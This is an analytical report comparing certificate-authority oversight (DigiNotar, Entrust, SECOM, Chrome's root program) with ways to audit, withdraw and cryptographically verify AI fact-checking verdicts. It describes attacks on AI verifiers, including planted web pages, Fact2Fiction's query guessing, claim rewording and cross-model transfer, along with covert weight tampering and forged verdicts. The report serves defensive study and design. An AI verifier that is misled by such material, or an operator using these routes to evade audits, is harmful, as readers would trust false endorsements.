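Expiry dates work better for programs than for people. A company that scans software packages could automatically refuse any verdict more than a day old and request a new one. Nothing forces a person to reject an expired verdict, and anyone who posts a screenshot can crop out the date.

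### Live links in place of copied text

A verifier could give people a link or a small panel instead of text, and either one would load the current verdict whenever somebody viewed it. A withdrawn verdict would then disappear from every page that used the panel. This would also expose invented screenshots, because a verdict that the verifier never gave would have no link.

A notice of withdrawal should appear where the verdict appears, because few people would follow a plain link to it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants opened any of a chatbot's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own study of AI-supported fact-checking, the evidence was in the same window, and the 208 participants overwhelmingly named it as the most useful information they had.

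A live panel would have the same problems as OCSP. The operator would learn who was reading about which claim, and the panel would need a rule for what to show when no answer came. Showing the last known verdict would be a soft fail. Showing nothing would be safer, and less disruptive than when a browser blocks a website, since the reader would lose only the verdict.

A platform could avoid the privacy problem by copying CRLite. It would download the full list of withdrawn verdicts and check posts against it on its own servers, so the verifier would never learn who had read the posts. X already hosts Grok's replies and many of the posts that quote them, so it could mark copies of a withdrawn reply. To catch screenshots, it would have to read the text in images and allow for small differences, which would cause some mistakes.

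None of this helps if people share a screenshot instead. Someone who wants to win an argument has no reason to share a link that might later show the endorsement was withdrawn.

### Notices to earlier users

The operator of a chatbot usually knows which accounts received a bad answer and could send a correction in the same conversation. Apart from the delay, this comes closest to the conditions in which Costello and colleagues found that corrections work. It requires the operator to keep a record of who received which verdict, which creates privacy risks.

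People seem to trust a chatbot more if it corrects its own mistake than if another source does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk with a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A correction then came from the same chatbot, from a web page or from a second chatbot presented as an expert. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally, though the groups were too small to rule out modest differences. People who were corrected by the original chatbot rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with about 4.8 in the other groups.

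This gives operators a reason to admit mistakes, which DigiNotar was slow to do. But the extra trust may be undeserved after a capture, because if the attacker still has a way in, the verifier can correct one falsehood and then endorse another. An operator would do better to close the gap before apologizing, or at least to say that it is still open.

Withdrawal notices would miss most of the people who saw a public verdict. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The operators could identify the people who made these requests, but many others read the replies, and some of them passed on copies. X could also notify accounts that had liked or reposted a withdrawn reply, but not someone who saw it in a private chat on another service.

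The wording of a notice matters most when the operator doesn't yet know which verdicts were false. After finding a planted page, it might withdraw every verdict that relied on the page and describe the claims as unverified. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, an unsure answer made people more likely to believe false headlines. In the study by He, Horne and Nevo, "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines. It lowered trust in true ones by 0.63 points in the first part of the study, but raised it by 0.19 in the second. A mass withdrawal could therefore reduce trust in true claims, just as Nikon's revocation took credentials away from honest photographers. The operator can limit this by checking the most widely read verdicts first and sending a second notice with the results.

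## Who audits a verifier and who can expel it

The certificate authority (CA) DigiNotar kept quiet for almost six weeks after it found the first false certificates, and the operator of a captured AI verifier would have similar reasons to stay quiet. CAs now have much less freedom to do this, because browser makers can stop trusting a CA that hides its mistakes or fails to fix them.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a CA to follow the Baseline Requirements, the rules that CAs and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum. No single organisation, including Google, can exempt a CA from them. An outside auditor must examine the CA at least once a year, without gaps in coverage. The CA must also report incidents publicly "regardless of perceived impact" and file a second report if it misses a deadline for fixing the problem.

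Chrome's trust in a CA does not automatically transfer to a buyer, and Google may require a new application. Chrome is also phasing out top-level keys that are more than 15 years old, so even a CA with a clean record has to replace its old keys to remain trusted. Google generally judges a CA by whether its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it.

### What DigiNotar's auditors had found

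In December 2008, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reported on DigiNotar's "extended validation" certificates, which require a more thorough check of the customer. De Bruijn (2008), in the *Independent Auditors' Report*, noted only one exception, a missing field for the customer's type of business. PwC had tested a selection of transactions and otherwise accepted management's statement that its controls protected the keys. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system met two European standards. The certificate was valid for three years, subject to yearly checks, but the intruder broke in seven and a half months after PwC issued it.

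Security experts had already warned in 2009 that DigiNotar stored passwords without encryption and ran old software with known holes, but the directors made no improvements. An Amsterdam court established this in a later lawsuit, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. It isn't clear whether PwC knew about the warning.

The auditors may have done what the standards required. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2012), the Dutch interior minister accepted a recommendation that auditors examine a certificate authority's computer systems as well as its management procedures. Auditors had also reported only departures from the rules, so a regulator could not tell what they had tested. Government officials had relied heavily on these reports before the break-in.

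On Mozilla's public forum, Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PwC's audit reports. Mozilla had not decided. The public normally saw only a one- or two-page statement, although an employee of another certificate authority (CA) mentioned that its auditors wrote 50 to 80 pages. One participant proposed that if a CA passed its audit and was then broken into, its auditor should be suspended for six months the first time, 12 months the second and life the third. That would encourage thorough work but also punish auditors for attacks that no reasonable audit could have predicted.

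Another participant suggested that CAs publish every certificate, because outsiders could check a list more easily than they could judge an audit. Certificate Transparency later did much the same.

An audit of an AI verifier could fail the way DigiNotar's did. An auditor might confirm that the operator has a written procedure for screening out planted pages without checking whether it works. A better audit would include attempts to manipulate the verifier, using methods such as Fact2Fiction. After the DigiNotar break-in, the Dutch government required yearly break-in tests for the certificate authorities that issue its certificates.

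### A public report about a missing form

CAs file their incident reports in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public tracker, where browser makers, competitors and anyone else can question them. SECOM's August 2026 report, *Missing Prior Notification and Approval for a Cross-Certificate*, shows how detailed these reports can be, even for an error with no known victim.

In April 2025, SECOM, a Japanese CA, signed a certificate linking one of its newer top-level keys to an older one that Chrome trusted. Two CAs run by another company, Japan Registry Services, already operated under the newer key, so Chrome began to trust them too. SECOM should have submitted a form and gotten Google's approval first. Google noticed the omission 16 months later, during a review.

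SECOM published a timeline, exact to the second in places, that includes a December 2024 exchange in which SECOM confirmed to Google that it owned both keys but did not mention the outside company. When an Apple employee asked about the effect on customers, SECOM disclosed that the two CAs had issued 53,990 certificates, of which 53,583 were still valid. SECOM found no fault in any of them and did not stop the two CAs from issuing more.

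SECOM also admits, in the report's section on where it "got lucky", that its own controls did not detect the problem. The report lists six remedies with due dates. Four were complete by 28 August, and the other two, including staff training, were due in September.

SECOM attributes the incident solely to its staff reviewing the new certificate without considering which other CAs it would affect. That explanation seems a little too simple, since SECOM also left Google only partly informed. But readers can make that criticism only because SECOM published the exchange. Microsoft's account of the Fox Tempest case gave readers much less to examine.

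### Why Chrome removed three authorities

Root programs pay close attention to what a CA does after an error. Chrome Security's *Chrome Browser Update* (2024) lists the four factors that matter most in an incident. Three concern the CA's conduct: whether it understands the cause, whether it commits to a convincing remedy with a timetable, and whether it has kept earlier promises. The fourth is how badly the incident affected security.

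*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes how Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, had been in trouble with root programs since 2020. In 2024, Entrust admitted issuing more than 26,000 certificates that broke the rules. According to *The Entrust distrust* (Nelson and Rowley, 2024), it then took no steps to revoke or replace them. Nelson and Rowley were writing for DigiCert, a competitor that stood to gain Entrust's customers.

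On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson, expressed disappointment in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) but did not dispute this history, writing, "We understand what led us here."

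Google gave almost the same reasons a year later when it removed Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, this time citing patterns of behaviour over the previous year (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025). Neither announcement named a particular error, which makes it hard for other CAs to tell how many failures are too many. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a CA showing such a pattern usually blames superficial causes, repeats mistakes and doesn't deliver promised changes.

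### Distrust from a set date

Removing a certificate authority all at once can break the websites of customers who did nothing wrong. This was a problem in 2011, when Microsoft delayed its automatic update removing DigiNotar by weeks in the Netherlands, according to *Certificate Authority Collapse* (Arnbak, 2012). The delay gave organisations time to replace their certificates but left users exposed.

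Chrome now has a less disruptive method, which uses the earliest date on the transparency logs' promises in each certificate. Entrust certificates dated up to 11 November 2024 continued to work until they expired, while later ones produced a full-page warning. Because the date comes from a log, a CA cannot avoid the limit by backdating its certificates unless a dishonest log operator helps it.

An Entrust certificate issued on the last permitted day with the maximum lifetime of 398 days would have worked until about 14 December 2025, so customers had up to 13 months to move to another CA. Companies could also set Chrome to keep trusting Entrust on their own computers. For Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, the last permitted day was 31 July 2025.

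Google uses the same method for retirements that are not meant to punish a pattern of failures. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, had a top-level key that did not meet Chrome's new rules. Instead of applying for a replacement, it accepted a cut-off of 30 September 2026 for certificates under that key.

A cut-off date suits a careless CA better than one that an attacker has broken into. It would not have protected anyone from DigiNotar's false certificates, because the intruder had created them before the browser makers knew about the attack. A platform would face the same choice with an AI verifier. If the operator had merely been slow to fix errors, the platform could refuse new verdicts and leave the old ones in place. If an attacker had broken into the verifier, the platform would also have to withdraw or recheck verdicts issued while the attacker had access.

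### A typo and a lawyer's letter

Strict rules can require a certificate authority (CA) to revoke certificates that are harmless. In July 2024, Microsoft's CA published a policy document that wrongly said its certificates lacked a technical setting. The certificates worked properly, but because they no longer matched the document, industry rules gave Microsoft five days to revoke them once it learned of the mismatch. About 75 million were still valid.

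Microsoft missed the five-day deadline for revoking the certificates. In *Failure to Revoke in 5 Days for 1962829*, Microsoft PKI Services explained that revoking them all at once would create revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, which some software could not process. It planned to revoke them in batches between May and November 2025 and expected many to expire before it revoked them.

One commenter asked whether Microsoft expected to remain a trusted CA, given that Entrust's removal had begun with a similar event. Another compared the revocation to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual. The comparison is fair about the danger to users, but the incident also showed that Microsoft could not have revoked those certificates quickly if they had been dangerous. Microsoft promised to divide its revocation lists into smaller parts.

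Other CAs have had trouble with the deadline too. Nelson and Rowley recall that in 2023 a manufacturer needed a month to replace 300 faulty DigiCert certificates, because revoking them within five days could have endangered consumers.

Another difficulty is that the best-informed critics are often competitors. Sectigo's compliance chief, Tim Callan, posted critical questions in Bugzilla about DigiCert's response to a court order that interfered with a revocation. In November 2024, DigiCert's lawyers sent Sectigo a letter that mentioned possible legal action and asked the company to ensure that his statements stopped. Sectigo's general counsel later published the letter (Holland, in *Threat of legal action to stifle Bugzilla discourse*).

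DigiCert replied that it had not wanted to discourage debate but had worried that competitors were posting half-truths to damage rivals and keep cases open. Mozilla called actions that discourage participation "deeply damaging" and asked participants to avoid aggressive behaviour. Another commenter complained that browsers had removed Entrust for far less and asked whether people thought DigiCert was "too big to fail".

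DigiCert's concern was reasonable, since a CA can profit from a competitor's removal. But DigiCert could have answered misleading posts in the same public thread. Sectigo was able to reject the letter, but a volunteer or a small company might have stopped asking questions. AI companies are also likely to find many of one another's errors, so an incident system for their verifiers would need some protection against such threats.

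### The power of browser makers

Only a few browser and operating system makers can expel a certificate authority (CA). Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* lets it include or remove certificates "at its sole discretion". Google and Microsoft also run their own CAs, so each could in principle treat a competitor harshly or itself leniently. In 2012, when no regulator had authority over ordinary website certificates, the Dutch minister noted the large role of the mostly American browser makers.

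Defenders of the system can point out that incident reports are public, so outsiders can compare how a browser maker treats different CAs. Root programs also decide separately, as they did about Fina. A browser maker has reason to be cautious about removing a CA, because its own users will see the warnings.

These safeguards work better against unfair removal than against excessive leniency. Removing a CA as large as DigiCert would force a very large number of websites to find another CA. A cut-off date would spread the work over months, but a root program could still hesitate to cause so much disruption.

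Government decisions can at least be appealed in court. The Rotterdam District Court (2013) reviewed an official decision about DigiNotar's certificates for legally recognised electronic signatures. It held that it was irrelevant whether anyone had misused the certificates, because nobody could guarantee their reliability after the break-in. The same standard would make sense for an AI verifier after a break-in, since proving that each suspicious verdict was false could take months.

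### Who could police AI verifiers

Several kinds of organisation could take over parts of this work:

| Candidate | What it could do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms such as X | Admit verifiers and stop displaying their verdicts | X's owner also makes Grok |
| App stores | Remove an app | Most chatbots do much more than check claims |
| Regulators | Demand documents and impose fines | Governments have an interest in some verdicts |
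| Outside evaluators | Test verifiers and publish the results | They have no right to internal records |
| Fact-checking networks | Write standards and certify methods | AI companies don't have to join |

Platforms are closest to having a root program's power because they control what their users see. X already uses this power over AI note writers, but its own Community Writer competes with the outsiders it admits, much as Google's CA competes with the other CAs that Chrome trusts. The conformance program for Content Credentials is a weaker model because it sets no security requirements for validators.

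The International Fact-Checking Network assesses human fact-checking organisations against a code of principles, which covers non-partisanship, openness about sources and methods, and honest corrections. Assessors could apply much of that code to an AI verifier without deciding whether each verdict was right. They would need access to its records to check whether it had corrected its errors.

Incident databases collect cases, but their maintainers cannot require an operator to explain them. The AI Incident Database has an entry on DuckDuckGo's rabies story, and so does the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's summary, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view.

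That summary gives the cause as "hallucination influenced by poisoned training or input data", which doesn't separate the two kinds of data. The difference matters because Search Assist had cited a planted article it found on the web, and retraining the model would not have removed the article. The summary also says that a news channel spread the false information, without making clear that a site posing as a news channel had helped to plant it.

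In a report like SECOM's, DuckDuckGo would have had to disclose when the false answer first appeared, how many people received it, why the system accepted the article and when each remedy was due. Its actual explanation was much shorter. The databases can preserve that explanation and let researchers compare it with other cases, but they cannot penalise a company for a poor one.

### What the law covers

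The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess each year how their services could harm elections and public debate, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly because its blue checkmark misled people about which accounts were genuine. Users could buy the mark without X meaningfully verifying who they were. A regulator can therefore punish a platform for a misleading endorsement system without ruling on each endorsement.

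The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems but does not list general fact-checking among high-risk uses. A revised directive on defective products covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a damaged reputation or money lost on a bad investment. Someone injured after following a verifier's false verdict about a medicine might have a claim, but someone who bought a fraudulent cryptocurrency it vouched for would have to rely on other laws.

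In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that exaggerate what their products do. In April 2025, it announced a proposed order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing put the detector's accuracy on general content at 53%. Such enforcement discourages inflated claims about average accuracy, but it does little about attacks on a few chosen subjects.

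People named in a false answer can sometimes sue for defamation, with mixed results. In 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to the journalist's disbelief of the answer. The same year, a court in Hamburg temporarily barred xAI from repeating a false statement by its chatbot Grok that the campaign group Campact received tax money.

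The Georgia decision is hard to apply to AI verifiers. A warning that users should check every answer is reasonable for a general chatbot, but people consult a verifier to avoid doing the checking themselves. Defamation law also offers little help when a falsehood harms the public without damaging anyone's reputation.

Contracts can fill part of the gap. When VASCO bought DigiNotar, months before the break-in became public, the sellers guaranteed in the contract that DigiNotar had taken all reasonable steps to secure its systems. The Amsterdam court ordered them to repay VASCO at least €3.4 million plus interest. A commentary in Computable points out that the judge examined the security actually in place and gave little weight to written policies. A company that buys verdicts on software packages could ask for a similar guarantee. The Gmail users in Iran had no such contract with DigiNotar,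 and most people who read a chatbot's answer are in the same position.

### Should anyone be able to expel an AI verifier?

The main argument for a power to expel verifiers is that public reporting needs a penalty behind it. SECOM answered detailed questions about a missing form because a certificate authority that loses Chrome's trust can hardly sell website certificates. An AI company that says little after an incident may lose nothing. Customers are unlikely to penalize a verifier themselves, because they cannot see most of its errors.

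The strongest objection to expelling verifiers for false verdicts is that somebody would have to decide what is true. Anyone with the right equipment can test whether a certificate has the wrong name or a missing field, but even professional fact-checkers often disagree. The body in charge would have to settle many contested questions, and verifiers would have an incentive to copy its opinions. A government with this power could remove a verifier for confirming an embarrassing story. A private body could become almost as powerful if every large platform followed its decisions.

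Chrome's emphasis on conduct suggests a way to reduce this danger. A platform could drop a verifier because its operator had hidden a break-in, refused an audit or repeatedly missed its own deadlines for repairs. The platform would not need an official position on a disputed political claim to act on any of these grounds. It could still abuse them, for example by demanding endless reports from a verifier whose verdicts are unwelcome, so the verifier's operator should be able to see the evidence and appeal.

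Such a scheme would still require some judgements about truth, because an operator can be at fault for leaving an error uncorrected only if the verdict was wrong. It could start with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether *Le Point* published a story or whether a software package sends files to an outside address. This would leave out many of the political claims that people most want to check, but disputes over those claims would also do the most to discredit the scheme.

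The penalty could also be limited, as Entrust's was. An expelled AI verifier could keep answering questions while platforms stopped attaching its labels to posts and programs stopped acting on its verdicts. Each platform could decide for itself, so one mistaken or politically motivated expulsion would not remove a verifier everywhere. Expulsion would do little for people who consult a chatbot directly, because they have no intermediary to reject its answers the way a browser rejects a certificate.

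## What a checkable AI verdict would contain

A platform can hold an operator responsible for a false verdict only if someone can work out how the verifier reached it. Asking the same question again may not help, because the web pages, the model or its instructions may have changed since. A verdict record would store the claim, the evidence, the system version and the output when the verifier answers.

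Some operators may not keep even a basic log. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a post on a company's site, points out that Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, records requests only if the customer turns logging on.

### What each field would reveal

| Field | Attack it would help to reveal | Attack it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim as submitted | Misleading wording or hidden text | A plain lie with planted pages behind it |
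| Search queries | Wording that sends the search to the wrong pages | Pages written to match sensible queries |
| Hash and stored copy of each source | A planted page that its author later edits or deletes | A planted page that reviewers also take for genuine |
| Model and instruction versions | An intruder's change to either | Manipulation of an unchanged model |
| Output, with reasons | A doctored screenshot | False reasons that sound plausible |
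| Confidence | A verdict that the model gave despite doubts | An attack that removes the doubts |
| Time | A backdated verdict | A campaign that began long before |
| Signature | A verdict forged by an outsider | A verdict signed by an intruder who controls the key |

The operator should store the claim exactly as it arrived, including formatting and invisible characters, because a cleaned-up version may lack the part that misled the model. If software reworded the claim before the model checked it, the operator should store both versions.

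The operator should publish a hash of each source when the verifier reads it and keep a copy of the text. An investigator can then establish what the verifier read, even if the author of a planted page deletes it the next day. Both are needed because nobody can reconstruct the text from a hash, and without a published hash the operator could have written the copy afterwards. The record should also list searches that found nothing relevant, since missing coverage may be the best evidence against a story.

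Storing all this would be cheap. Suppose each verdict relied on ten pages with 50 kilobytes of text each. Storing the pages for all 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that Grok and Perplexity received on X between February and September 2025 would have taken about 0.84 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Copyright and personal information in the stored pages would probably cause more trouble than the storage.

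The confidence score is the least reliable field in a verdict, because it comes from the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. It is still worth recording, because a low score would let a program detect the kind of doubt that appeared only in the models' written reasons in Wu and colleagues' tests.

A hash in the version field shows which model file the operator used, but not whether that file is a faithful copy of the model its maker released. Operators often compress models by storing each weight (one of the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) less precisely. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that compression without tampering produces slightly different files on different computers, so an auditor who repeats the process has to accept some mismatch. A rule loose enough to accept the untampered files caught every case of tampering that affected at least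 0.2% of the weights. In a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights, someone might therefore alter about two million without being detected.

### What different proofs establish

Several kinds of proof could accompany a record:

| Proof | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of the verifier's key issued this record |
| Log entry | The record existed by a certain time and nobody has altered it since |
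| Attested hardware | The machine started with a particular version of the software |
| Cryptographic proof of computation | A particular model produced this output from this input |

A verdict can contain all four and still be false, for example if the model accepts a planted page as genuine.

Signatures and log entries require very few resources, but an intruder who controlled the verifier's servers could obtain both for a verdict that no model had produced. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence about the computation itself.

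### Running the model again

Giving the same model the same input again and comparing the outputs often fails as a test, even when nobody has tampered with anything and the operator has turned off random choices. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A busy server groups requests differently from one moment to the next, which changes the order of the additions. Once a rounding difference changes one word, the rest of the answer may change too.

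*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers. Special software can remove this variation, but only if the auditor uses the same hardware and software as the operator.

Their own method tolerates small differences. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually chooses it partly at random, with the randomness determined by a number called a seed. The operator shares the seed with the auditor, who feeds the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same token at each position. More than 98% of tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives.

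Checking each position separately matters a lot because, if 98% of tokens match and the mismatches are independent, a completely new run would reproduce a 100-token answer only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰).

With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. Many verdicts are shorter, so an auditor would have to combine several to detect such a subtle change. A cruder change, such as an intruder replacing "false" with "true", would show up sooner, because the trusted copy would probably give a very different word at that position. The main limitation is that the auditor needs a copy of the model, which makers of closed models rarely hand over.

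Other methods record a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could write any verdict by hand, run the model over it and produce a correct fingerprint. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares the operator's run with an idealised calculation at full precision. Rounding errors in an honest run stay within a predictable range, while a substituted model deviates much further.

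### Hardware that identifies its software

Some processors can produce evidence of what software they are running, a process called attestation. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. An auditor can then compare the measurement with that of an approved version. Everyone who relies on the result has to trust the chip maker's keys, much as they would have to trust a certificate authority's.

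Attestation takes little computing power or time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss shrank with larger workloads. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), one attestation took about 1.2 seconds, and an operator wouldn't need a new one for every verdict.

The measurement covers only what the machine loads at launch. If a verifier fetches its instructions from a database afterwards, an intruder could change them without affecting the measurement. To prevent this, the operator would have to include the instructions in the measured software. The measurement can't cover search results, because they always arrive after launch.

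Physical access is another problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards designs that run fast but give up resistance to physical attacks. Nvidia lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the things its H100 protection does not cover, as noze notes. This matters most when the suspect is the operator, who may have the machine in its own building, just as Adam Horshack had the Nikon camera.

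### Cryptographic proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof does not depend on the hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights. For each answer, it then computes a proof that this exact model turned this input into this output. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or running the model.

Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical for language models in late 2025. A year later they are feasible but still take a lot of computation. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof was about 141 megabytes, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

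Proofs for all the requests to Grok and Perplexity mentioned above would have cost about $107,000, at 6.4 cents each. That price assumes a 32-billion-parameter model and at most 4,096 tokens per request, but a verifier that reads ten web pages may need many more tokens. An operator could instead generate proofs only for disputed verdicts, as long as the record preserved the full input and the seed.

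The proof requires a calculation with exactly one correct result, so Solberg's system replaces ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic throughout. This changes the model slightly. On one test text, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model ranked the same next token highest as the original did at 86.3% of positions. Converting two newer models lowered their scores on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics by less than two percentage points. The operator would have to use the whole-number version for its everyday verdicts, because a proof about that version would not show that a different version had computed its verdicts correctly.

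Solberg's proofs also leak information about the weights. After about 20,000 proofs, a closed model's weights would no longer be secret, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and works with a much larger model of about 400 billion parameters, with proofs of about 19 megabytes. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve by default checks only one token per proof, and a reply that somebody has cut short passes as complete. That would be a serious gap in a verifier, because somebody could cut "True, but only of the 2019 law" to "True".

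### Rechecking a proof and reviewing a verdict

Anthropic used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so an invalid step fails whether the proof was written by a careful mathematician, a careless one or an AI system. A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean and covers the thing they care about. The Lean proof covers only the protocol. The team tested the programs that carry it out but did not prove them correct, so a programming error could still let a false result through.

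News claims have no equivalent of the kernel. The evidence consists of pages that people wrote, and a website's report that something happened does not logically prove that it did. Two honest reviewers can read the same complete record and reach different verdicts, although the record should help them find where they disagree.

Software can check parts of a verdict. Suppose a verifier endorses a claim that unemployment rose by a third, from 4.2% to 5.6%. A program can confirm the arithmetic (1.4 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 33%) and check that both figures appear in the stored copy of the source. A person has to judge whether the source is genuine and whether the two figures measure the same thing. Automating the routine checks would give reviewers more time for these questions, where planted evidence can cause errors.

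### Checks from several network locations

A second opinion can help where proof is impossible, as long as the same trick doesn't fool both reviewers. CAs recently adopted a rule based on this idea. To test whether an applicant controls a website, a CA often gives the applicant a code to place there and then looks for it. But internet traffic follows routes that networks announce to one another, and an attacker can announce a false route to the site. If the CA's request follows that route, the attacker can supply the code and receive the certificate.

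Attackers have obtained certificates this way, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024). Because some of these hijacks affect only part of the internet, the ballot proposed that CAs repeat the check from several distant places. Every CA and browser maker that voted supported it. According to SwissSign, a CA, the requirement is two remote locations from September 2025, rising in stages to five by December 2026. Under the rule, as reproduced in the unofficial copy *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, the locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart and a CA must not reuse confirmations from an earlier attempt. If CAs could reuse them, an attacker could hijack one route at a time and collect the confirmations separately.

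The rule also requires locations in at least two of the regions served by the registries that hand out internet addresses. In *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, Bonjean (2026) asked whether this meant servers in different regions or addresses from different registries. One participant remembered the purpose as getting addresses from different registries. Henry Birge-Lee, who has researched these attacks, replied that a server's physical location affects routes much more than the origin of its address. His research found that even servers from a single cloud company gave enough protection if they were far enough apart.

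The forum has also been revising what CAs must record about their checks. From 15 March 2027, their logs for email certificates must include the domain, the information they validated, the method they used, and the date and time. The forum dropped a requirement to record the version number of the rules, because the number was unclear and the date is enough to identify which rules applied. The date would not be enough for an AI verifier, because its operator can change its instructions at any time without publishing them.

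### How much three AI verifiers would help

Suppose a platform labels a claim "verified" only if three AI verifiers endorse it, and an attack fools each of them 30% of the time. The protection depends heavily on whether they fail together:

- independent failures: 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 2.7%
- fooling the earlier verifiers makes fooling the next one 80% likely: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 19.2%

For the reader, what counts is how far the label should raise confidence in a claim that the attacker may have targeted. Assume, as in the earlier example, that the claim is as likely true as false and that each verifier endorses 95% of true claims. If they make independent mistakes on true claims, all three endorse 85.7% of them (0.95³):

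- one verifier: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%
- three verifiers that the attack fools independently: 0.857 ÷ (0.857 + 0.027) ≈ 97%
- three verifiers that it tends to fool together: 0.857 ÷ (0.857 + 0.192) ≈ 82%

In the last case, two extra verifiers add only six points, and about one in seven true claims loses its label instead of one in 20.

Research on attacks that transfer between models suggests that planted evidence is closer to the last case. Wu and colleagues' passages, refined against a stand-in model, misled 11 models. The success rate for each model doesn't show how often one passage fools several of them, but rates that are high enough must overlap. On scientific claims, with five of the ten passages planted, the attack reversed 85% of the verdicts by a Llama model, 82% of those by GPT-4o and 66% of those by a third model. If all three models judged the same claims, the attack fooled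 all of them on at least 33%, which is what remains after subtracting the 15%, 18% and 34% of claims on which it failed, assuming none of those claims overlap. If the models failed independently, the figure would be 46%.

He and colleagues found something similar with whole systems. Their attack imitates how the fact-checker InFact divides a claim into questions, but it also worked on DEFAME, which plans its checks differently.

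Attacks that reword the claim may transfer less well. Ou and colleagues' rewrites fooled their stand-in 36.6% of the time and three other systems between 18.8% and 31.4% of the time. The share of successes against the stand-in that carried over to another system was therefore at most about 51% to 86%, depending on the system. Replacing the 80% with those figures gives a joint success rate of at most 8% to 22%, so the true rate for rewording probably lies between the two calculations.

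The debate over registries suggests that a platform would gain more from verifiers that use different evidence than from verifiers made by different companies. Models from three companies add little diversity if they all search the open web. Instead, one verifier could search the web, another only the archives of established news organisations, and a third only official records. A planted blog post would reach only the first. The other two would often find nothing on a local or very recent event, and the platform would have to leave claims about it unlabelled.

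Repeated attempts weaken any such scheme. The rule for CAs doesn't limit the number of attempts, and a similar gap would help an attacker who can keep submitting new versions of a claim. If each attempt has a 2.7% chance of success, the attacker is more likely than not to get the label within 26 independent attempts. At 19.2%, four are enough. A platform could limit resubmissions, and the record of each claim would help an auditor notice 26 versions of the same one.

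### How much of the record to publish

The main objection to verdict records is that they would help attackers plan, as published reasons helped the Fact2Fiction attack. "Fact2Fiction" reports that this attack needed only 6.3% to 12.5% as many planted passages as an earlier attack to do about as well.

But hiding the records would not stop this attack, because anyone can get the reasons by asking the verifier. The operator would have to withhold the reasons from users too in order to keep them from attackers.

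Some fields, such as the verifier's search queries, are more sensitive than others. Much of Fact2Fiction's success depended on guessing these queries, and publishing them would save an attacker from having to guess. Most readers can judge a verdict from its sources and reasons, so the operator could show the queries only to auditors without much loss to anyone else.

Delaying publication works best for claims that people soon forget and gives less protection for rumours that return every year, such as those about vaccines. The delay would also have to outlast the public's interest in the claim, because planting evidence can take less than a day, as it did with the hot-dog champion story.

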